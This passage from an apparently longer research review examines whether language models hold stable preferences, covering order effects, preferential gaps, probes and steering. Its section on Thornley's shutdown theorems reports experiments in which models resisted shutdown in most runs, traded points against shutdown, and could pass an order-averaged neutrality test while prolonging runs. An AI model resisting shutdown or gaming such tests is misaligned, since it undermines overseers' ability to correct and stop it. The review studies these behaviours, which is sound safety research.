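| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Across all sixteen configurations, the two measures correlate at about −0.5. The most "coherent" model's choices responded to the improvements least often. Some of its flat curves may come from pairs so unequal that no step on the ladder could change the choice. But a preferential gap would also produce a flat curve and pass.

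The score is strict in the other direction, since one changed answer out of twenty can make a curve fail. This probably affected the base model most, because Ajayi and colleagues scored it from its probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counted. A dip completes a cycle only if the model's majority choice changes, so real cycles affect at most 40.5 percent of the curves, and perhaps far fewer.

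Even a real cycle in a model's answers doesn't show that its preferences are intransitive. Suppose a model has no ranking of happiness against alligators. If it is forced to choose, it can pick A over B one time and B over A+ another. Those two answers are arbitrary, so they don't contradict its preference for A+ over A.

Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores in personal freedom and religion, where values are contested, and the highest in questions about life and species. We might expect this if models have gaps in their preferences where people disagree, but the comparison is weak because it rests on only three ladders on personal freedom, one on religion and four on life and species.

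### What the shutdown theorems need

The difference between indifference and a missing preference matters most for a group of theorems about shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. In an earlier version of the paper, he also says that more patient agents will sacrifice more to interfere.

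Benavoli and colleagues summarise the argument in two steps. First, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. Second, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

Thorstad lists six conditions for the first step, including menu-independence and transitivity but not completeness. Completeness matters in the second step. Let P be an outcome where someone presses the button, and let U and U+ be outcomes where nobody does, with the agent getting slightly more done in U+. Suppose the agent prefers U+ to U but has no preference between P and either of them. If its preferences were complete, it would have to be indifferent between P and each of them, which would make U and U+ equal and contradict its preference for U+. An agent with a complete ordering that notices small differences in its work will therefore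 nearly always care whether someone presses the button, but an agent with gaps in its preferences need not care.

Thornley's proposed solution depends on this. The agent would have a preference between two possible courses of events only if they are the same length. It would rather get more done than less in a given time, but it would not prefer a long run to a short one, however much more it could do in the long one. These gaps in preference must therefore persist even when one option is made much better.

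### Do order effects take a policy outside the theorems?

At first sight, neither step applies to a policy that reverses its choices when the options are reordered. The policy has no single preference relation to which the conditions could apply, and if adding an option changes how it ranks two others, it violates menu-independence.

A policy that fails a theorem's conditions can still behave as the theorem predicts, even though the proof no longer applies. A policy might have a different complete ordering in each frame, yet prefer the shutdown button to stay unpressed in all of them. Thornley's reasoning would then apply within each frame. A policy with one ordering and a position bias is hardly safer. In the portfolio experiment, position decided many close choices but none where one option was better in every respect. An agent halfway through a valuable task may much prefer finishing it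 to shutting down, and order would then have little influence.

Thorstad doubts, for a different reason, that the theorem leads to catastrophe. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not treat ignoring the request as equivalent to obeying it. Benavoli and colleagues likewise argue that the agent's preference about shutting down has to depend on the instruction, which should take absolute priority over the task. This context dependence is useful because an instruction gives the agent information about what someone wants.

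Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned models partway through a list of maths problems that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the user's message told them to comply, the rates fell to 2 percent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 for Grok 4. The instruction gave the models new information, so the change isn't a framing effect.

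Benavoli and colleagues also mention that, in the same experiments, most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. This is closer to a framing effect, although placement does carry some information. The system prompt normally takes precedence, so moving the instruction there should have made the models resist less.

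### Could order effects supply the gaps?

The slot-bound choices of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 resemble the gaps Thornley wants in one respect, since raising the later payment hardly affected them. But they occurred only with some time horizons, so any gap between early and late payments was not stable.

Order effects also tend not to occur where Thornley's proposal needs missing preferences. They are strongest between options close in value, whereas the proposal requires the agent to lack a preference between histories of different lengths, even when one is much more valuable than the other. The proposal also requires clear preferences between histories of the same length, and order effects there would only make the agent less competent.

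Nor does following the order of a list amount to neutrality. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained reinforcement-learning agents to choose evenly between history lengths. They measured this by

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

where L is the length of the history and the sum is over the available lengths. With two lengths, the score is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Suppose a policy must choose between a two-step plan and a five-step plan, and always takes the first on the list. Its neutrality is 0 in each order, but if we average its choices over the two orders before applying the formula, it scores a perfect 1. A shutdown test that relied on order averaging could therefore pass a policy that reliably prolongs its run whenever the longer plan comes first. An agent that writes its own list of plans would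 also control the order.

By contrast, Cullen and colleagues trained agents that came close to the best possible neutrality in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a grid collecting coins. The agents also collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game. This suggests that training can produce the behaviour Thornley wants, at least in small environments.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent give up rewards. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only about half the time, and would do the same even if the longer game offered a thousand coins. But in the sweetening test, ignoring any improvement to one option is what identifies a preferential gap. The same property that makes the agent not care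 whether its run is lengthened also makes it give up the coins.

### Would losses remove the reversals?

The usual argument that gaps won't last is that they can be exploited. The policy in the table with a complete ordering and a bonus for label A can also be exploited at temperature zero. Suppose someone gives it $5,900 and offers to swap the money for the car, with the car as option A. It accepts. They then offer $1,600 for the car, with the money as option A, and it accepts again, losing $4,300 overall.

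Money-pump arguments for completeness have the same structure. An agent with a gap between the car and each sum could make both trades without ever choosing something it ranks below what it holds. On this argument, rational agents should close such gaps, and we might expect training to close them too. But the policy that just lost $4,300 had a complete ordering, and it lost the money because it chose by label.

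Agents with gaps in their preferences can also protect themselves without filling those gaps. The economist Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that such an agent can keep what it has unless it is offered something it prefers. It would then refuse to swap $5,900 for the car, the car for $5,900, or $1,600 for the car. These choices look intransitive because the agent also prefers $5,900 to $1,600, but it never ends up with something worse than it had at the start.

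Another policy is to never accept something worse than an option already given up. The policy allows the first trade but not the second. It needs a record of past trades, which a language model doesn't have if each offer comes in a separate call.

Whether training pushes a model towards any of these solutions depends on the reward. If developers train a policy on sequences of trades and reward it for what it holds at the end, it will do better once its swaps no longer depend on order. It could achieve this by learning a sharper ranking, losing its label bias or adopting Mandler's rule. The reward penalises exploitable behaviour rather than incomplete preferences, and it does so only if training includes such trades.

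Ordinary training for competence may be a greater threat to the gaps Thornley wants. If agents are rewarded for every coin, one that prefers longer games will earn more than a neutral one, even if nobody tries to exploit the neutral agent. This is why Cullen and colleagues had to design a special reward.

### Trading points against shutdown

If models had gaps involving their own shutdown, those gaps might show up in experiments where avoiding shutdown means giving up points. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. The prompt told them to maximise their points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty at a level from 0 to 10, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power. In a sixth category, choosing 2 earned free time instead. Each model gave 50 answers at every level.

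A model's choices in a category counted as coherent if they changed substantially and significantly with the level, and always in the same direction. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and category met this standard. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none. Three of the five coherent combinations were for deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, stopped choosing 3 once the level of deletion reached about the middle of the scale. For shutdown, four of the eight models showed a weak trade-off and four showed none.

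Mikaelson and colleagues take the results to suggest that current models lack unified preferences, but the criterion misses some obvious kinds of coherence. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 did not vary its choices with the level of shutdown. A policy that gives the instruction to maximise points priority over shutdown would behave the same way, and it could have a complete preference ordering.

The criterion also treats small dips as instability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices ranged from 0 to 100 percent as the level of shutdown rose, but still counted as a weak trade-off because the change was not always in the same direction. With 50 answers per level, a share near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so some dips will occur by chance.

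They also tried telling the models that this was the final round. A model that had avoided shutdown only to keep earning points would then have no reason to avoid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices stayed much the same, while other models' responses became stronger or weaker. A model's reason for avoiding shutdown matters for Thornley's proposal, because avoiding it to earn more later reflects the kind of preference for longer histories that he wants to remove.

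The game could test for a gap more directly if the experimenters fixed the level of shutdown and varied the points. Suppose the option that leads to shutdown gave 3, 30 or 300 points, and its number and place on the list changed at random. A policy with a gap between stopping early and carrying on should choose that option about equally often at all three point values, while a policy that trades off shutdown against points should choose it more often as the points increase.

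Testers could use *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method that Thornley helped to develop, to run a similar test outside games. The method inserts a shutdown request into a recorded run of an agent and lets the agent verify that the request is genuine. Testers could insert the same request at points with different amounts of valuable work left. If the agent resisted more often when more work remained, it would lack the preference gaps that the proposal depends on.

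## Is there a stable ordering inside the model that its answers only partly show?

A model's answer comes at the end of a long computation, and a ranking could exist earlier in that computation without showing clearly in the answer. Suppose the model gives each option X an internal value v(X), and its choices in frame f follow

log-odds of X over Y = k_f [v(X) − v(Y)] + b_f

where k_f is how much the values count in that frame and b_f is a push from position, labels or wording. We can call this noisy access. The frame changes k and b, but v has no subscript because the values stay the same. If the context selected among several orderings, we would have to write v_f instead, and if the model had no ranking, nothing inside it would play the role of v.

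If noisy access is the right explanation, researchers should be able to find a signal for v inside the model that stays the same across frames and predicts choices between options in new pairs. Altering that signal should change the model's choices. Reversals should also shrink when averaging, reasoning or a repair to the model weakens b_f.

### Reading values from activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A linear probe is a set of weights w that turns activations h into a single score, w·h. Researchers fit the weights so that the score matches something they have already measured.

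In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues gave models one outcome at a time and trained probes on the activations to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's fitted utility. The probes did better in deeper layers and in larger models, where their scores predicted the model's choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. Since the probes used activations from a single outcome, much of the information needed to rank the outcomes must be available before the model compares them.

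This experiment supports only one of the predictions. Mazeika and colleagues did not report altering the signal to see whether choices changed. They used reworded and translated questions to check the fitted values, but not the probes.

A probe of this kind can also find an ordering that the model does not use. It gives every outcome a number, so the ordering it produces is always complete and transitive. If the model's preferences had gaps or cycles, the probe would still produce such an ordering and would only be less accurate.

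Training on choices averaged over both orders makes this more likely. Suppose a model always takes whichever of X and Y comes first, but X beats 70 of 100 other outcomes and Y beats 60. The fitted values will put X above Y, and the probe will learn to indicate a preference for X that never affects the model's choice between the two. The probe can also pick up any property that tends to accompany high values, such as a large sum of money, whether or not the model uses that property when it chooses.

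Nor can a linear probe show whether the model values each option separately or only compares them. For two options,

w·[h(X) − h(Y)] = w·h(X) − w·h(Y)

so a probe on the difference between two options is equivalent to one that scores each option and subtracts. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, makes this point about probes that predict which of two replies a person preferred. An earlier version of the paper reported that a linear probe was right 84.5 percent of the time and concluded that the model encodes preference as a comparison. When Kirin measured it again on the same model and data, accuracy was about 61 percent, and Kirin withdrew the conclusion. These are people's preferences rather than the model's own, but the drop is a reason for caution about probes tested on pairs.

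### A signal that changes choices

The best evidence that a model uses such a signal comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete, much like our choice between medical records and court letters. They drew the tasks from a pool of 6,000 and put each pair in a random order. They fitted a value to each task, then trained a probe to predict that value from the activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task.

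The probe's scores for new tasks correlated with the tasks' fitted values at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers trained the probe without a whole topic, such as maths, the correlations for that topic's tasks were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on another network's representation of the same text did worse, so the signal probably contains more than a description of the task.

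Gilg and colleagues then altered the signal in Gemma. As the model read a pair of tasks, they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the size and sign of the change, the model chose a given task anywhere from about 1 percent to about 99 percent of the time. They tested all 150 pairs in both orders. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

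The push was strong enough to override position, but we don't know how it compares with the natural differences between tasks. A push in the same direction also raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent, so the signal may be a general representation of good and bad that influences much else besides task choice. The same method did not work on Qwen, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's. Being able to read a value from a model's activations therefore doesn't guarantee that altering it will change the model's choices.

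### One direction, several orderings

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the signal carries over when the prompt gives the model a different persona. An "evil" persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's, at −0.15. The probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24 when applied to activations under that persona. That correlation is weak, but we would expect a negative one if the probe were still tracking the assistant's preferences. Pushing activations along the assistant's direction also controlled the choices of all six other personas.

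It is tempting to treat a shared direction as a shared ranking, but they are different things. The probe's score for a task in context f is

v_f(X) = w·h_f(X)

and even if w is the same in every context, the activations h_f(X) can change. In one test, Gemma's probe rated benign responses above harmful ones by 4.5 points under the assistant and below them by 1.2 points under the evil persona. The same direction gave opposite orderings. So the experiment supports a common way of representing value, but the values themselves depend on the persona.

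A persona is more than a frame, because telling a model to be evil changes whose preferences it should express. A signal that ignored the instruction would be a poor guide to the model's choices. Even when the researchers changed only one line of a ten-sentence biography, to make the character love or hate some subject, the score of the related task, out of 50, usually changed the most. To test for a context-free preference, we need changes that should make no difference to what the model prefers.

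The news articles and Reddit posts from the deployment-context experiments would make a good test. An experimenter could train a probe in one writing task and apply it in the others, reading each option in both positions. If the choices changed but the scores did not, the change would come from k or b, as noisy access predicts. If the scores changed along with the choices, the model would have a different ordering in each context. If the scores changed erratically and the probe stopped predicting choices, the direction the probe reads might have moved. Gilg and colleagues cite work by Andrew Lampinen and co-workers in which directions for seemingly stable features such as factuality changed during a conversation.

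A 2025 study by Yi-Long Lu and co-workers found a "Valence-Assent Axis" in Qwen2.5-14B. Altering it changed the model's answers to questions about value, sentiment and truth. This makes it more plausible that models have a general evaluative signal, but a signal this broad need not contain one fixed ranking of outcomes.

### Signals for patience and fairness

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that almost always took the first payment listed when the deadline was one to five years away. Using simpler prompts that offered a short-term and a long-term option, they trained a probe to distinguish short-term from long-term preferences. The probe was 99.2 percent accurate at layer 26, but shifting the activations along a direction derived from it had only a weak effect there and worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, the shift multiplied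 the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

The researchers could therefore best change a preference somewhere other than where it was easiest to read. In the same part of the network, a probe could also read how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, which is unrelated to preference, with over 95 percent accuracy. High probe accuracy in a region therefore does not mean that the region is specific to preference.

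Several methods and prompt styles identified the same group of layers, but this is weaker evidence than finding the same signal in each style. The researchers did find that time horizons, from seconds to centuries, lay roughly in order in the activations, so the position-driven answers probably don't come from failing to represent the deadline. The model may represent it but not connect it with the delivery dates. That would be a failure to use information, as noisy access requires, but the information is about time, so it doesn't show that the model had ranked the two payments before choosing between them by position.

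The test that comes closest to moving a signal between frames uses a money game. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) asked models what share of a pot to offer another player. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a purely selfish player should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half. When the same sums were presented as a currency trader deciding on a discount for an institutional buyer, the models' offers moved towards zero.

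The researchers built a control vector from the currency version. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and took the difference between the activations. They then added this vector at various strengths while the models played the plain game. Offers moved towards zero when they added it in one direction and towards half in the other. Even Gemma 3, which offered nothing in the plain game, made more equal offers when the vector was strong enough.

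A direction found in one version of the game can change choices in another. But the researchers built it from instructions to be fair or selfish, so it may reproduce the effect of such an instruction rather than alter a value the model already used. They did not report how strong the signal was in each version before steering. If it was equally strong in both, something later in the computation must explain the different offers. If it was weaker in the currency version, the model was giving fairness less weight there. That could be reasonable, since sharing a pot with a person and giving a bank a discount are different outcomes even when the sums match. Cook and colleagues also got less consistent results when they steered models in a job-search game, where the player accepts a wage or waits for a better one.

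### How order enters the computation

Position bias has causes unrelated to value. In most current language models, attention lets each token use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. If X is listed before Y, the model processes X without information about Y, then processes Y with information about X. Swapping the options reverses this.

The model also needs to know where each token is. Many models do this by rotating the lists of numbers that determine attention, so that the score between a token at position i and an earlier one at position j is

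qᵢᵀ R(i − j) kⱼ

where q represents what the later token is looking for, k represents what the earlier one offers, and R is a rotation that depends only on the distance between them. When the model is about to answer, the second option is usually closer than the first. The same words at a different distance can get a different amount of attention.

This helps to explain why the bonus for being listed first need not be constant. A high return in the first portfolio can affect how the model processes the second, but not the other way round. The bonus can then depend on which portfolio comes first, and when it does, subtracting the results from the two orders gives the wrong value gap.

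One-directional attention also limits what probes can show, because the activations on the first option's words cannot depend on the second option. A probe on those words will give the first option the same score whatever follows it, so a constant score is not evidence of a menu-independent value. Probing the second option is informative because its activations can change with the first.

One could remove order effects by changing the architecture so that the two options can't attend to each other, have the same position numbers, and both feed into the answer. One could also let the options attend to each other in both directions and treat their positions symmetrically. Wang and co-workers' *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* and the later *Set-LLM* are two attempts to make models insensitive to order. Even with such changes, if the first option is always labeled "A", a preference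 for that letter will make the model favor whichever option comes first.

Once a repair is complete, the model gives the same answer in both orders, whether or not it has a ranking. A model with no preference between medical records and court letters might now choose the longer description every time. Its answers would stop reversing only because its arbitrary choices now depended on length instead of position. On questions with right answers, a rise in accuracy would show that position had kept the model from using information it already had, but preferences have no answer key to measure accuracy against.

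If a model has a stable ranking, its choices after correcting for order effects should form few cycles, shift toward an option when that option is slightly improved, and agree with the choices it already made consistently in both orders. In the portfolio experiment, the simplest correction, averaging the log-odds of the two orders, left few cycles. This suggests that, for most portfolios, the model has a stable ranking that its answers only partly show. The evidence is weaker for close calls, where a consistent habit could decide between options the model doesn't rank.

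### When a model sees the flaw in only one order

*Tampered ML* (2026) tests how well models judge machine-learning research by having them choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. Each choice therefore has a correct answer, which preference experiments lack. The paper reports that models often pick the original when the two designs appear in one order but not in the other. A separate model read the explanations given in the order where the choice was correct and judged whether they identified the flaw. For Claude Opus 4.6, 92 percent did, although its position bias was among the most visible, compared with 75.7 percent for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

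Most of these correct answers were not lucky guesses, so the models could identify the flaw in one order and still chose the flawed design in the other. This resembles what noisy access would produce. We don't know whether the models failed to identify the flaw in the other order or identified it but gave it too little weight. The judge already had a description of the flaw, which may have made its grading lenient. The flaw was also a fact the models could find, whereas in a choice between two jobs there may be no preference to find until the model chooses.

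### Does more reasoning help?

If position biases a model's quick answers, reasoning first might make its answers reflect its values more accurately. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that when reasoning models answered questions about several documents, their accuracy depended less on where the relevant document was. It concludes that using more tokens for reasoning is an effective general remedy for position bias.

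That conclusion doesn't carry over easily to preferences. In the portfolio experiment, position bias mostly grew when small models explained their reasoning before choosing. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the explanations give earlier words new ways to influence later ones, or rationalise a choice that position has already determined. These models were not reasoning models, which may explain some of the difference. Reasoning came with fewer reversals in the voting dilemma and the gamble-pricing experiments, but had mixed effects in the sweetening experiment.

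The kind of question may explain much of this. If one option is better for a reason the model can work out, more reasoning gives it more chances to find that reason in either order. If the options are close and no argument settles the matter, the first consideration that comes up may decide the answer. Further reasoning may then build on that consideration, making each answer more decisive without making the answers agree across the two orders.

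Comparing long and short reasoning within a model can also mislead. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied numerical estimates in which one side of a threshold was "bad" by the model's own values. In most models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias, and for Claude Opus 4.7 this held for eight of nine questions. But most models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side. A model that starts there may reason longer and end up with a less biased estimate, even if the extra reasoning does not reduce the bias.

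Order can influence how long a model reasons. In *Tampered ML*, several models wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the original design came second. A proper test of whether the amount of reasoning affects reversals would assign that amount at random, present the same options in both orders, and count how often the choice changes.

Reasoning may do even less to reduce the effects of context, because the context also shapes the reasoning. Trhlik and colleagues let models reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing, and their choices still varied with the writing task. When writing a news article, the models settled on an answer about halfway through their reasoning, but when writing a vlog script, they settled in the final third. Repeating the experiments with single-token answers produced broadly the same pattern, so reasoning neither created nor removed the context effect.

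### Larger models and bigger differences

Two claims about more capable models seem to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects and preference cycles become rarer as models grow. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, was the most sensitive to the writing task.

Both can be true, because less noise makes a difference between contexts easier to see. Suppose the value gap between X and Y is 0.2 in a news article and −0.2 in a Reddit post. A model with noise τ = 1 picks X 55 percent of the time in the article and 45 percent in the post. A model with τ = 0.1 picks X 88 percent of the time in the article and 12 percent in the post. Within each context, the second model is much more consistent and would produce fewer cycles. It also appears far more sensitive to context, though the value gap changes by the same amount in both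 models.

The detailed results for the 50 outcomes suggest that something like this happened. The second column gives the share of comparisons in which an outcome's rank changed significantly between two contexts.

| Model | Significant changes in rank | Average change in rank | Largest exchange rate divided by smallest (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 2.7 places | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 1.5 places | 2.15 |
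| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 2.9 places | 2.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% | 3.0 places | 2.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 2.6 places | 3.68 |

Claude's outcomes moved about as far in its ranking as Llama 3.1 8B's did, but nearly three times as many of Claude's changes were significant. More of the 8B model's movement was probably noise. The larger Llama model's outcomes moved only about half as far on average as the 8B model's, yet a larger share of its changes were significant. Counting significant changes would therefore make the larger Llama model look more sensitive to context than the 8B model, although its ranking moved less.

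Noise alone cannot explain the results, because it should have made the small model's exchange rates vary most, and Claude's varied more than those of any other model. Much of Claude's instability concerned money. It gave more weight to outcomes involving debt when it was writing for Reddit, and its money outcomes moved four places on average, while outcomes about itself, such as being replaced, moved only 1.3. So Claude's values, as far as choices can measure them, seem to change with the task in some domains and hardly at all in others.

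Size may explain little of the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B. The two also differ in developer, training data and tuning, and a more capable model may be better at working out what suits a Reddit post. The two Llama models are a closer comparison, and the larger one changed less on average. Mazeika and colleagues compared many more models, but their cycle rates come from one kind of prompt. A model could have almost no cycles within any one context and still need a different v for each context.
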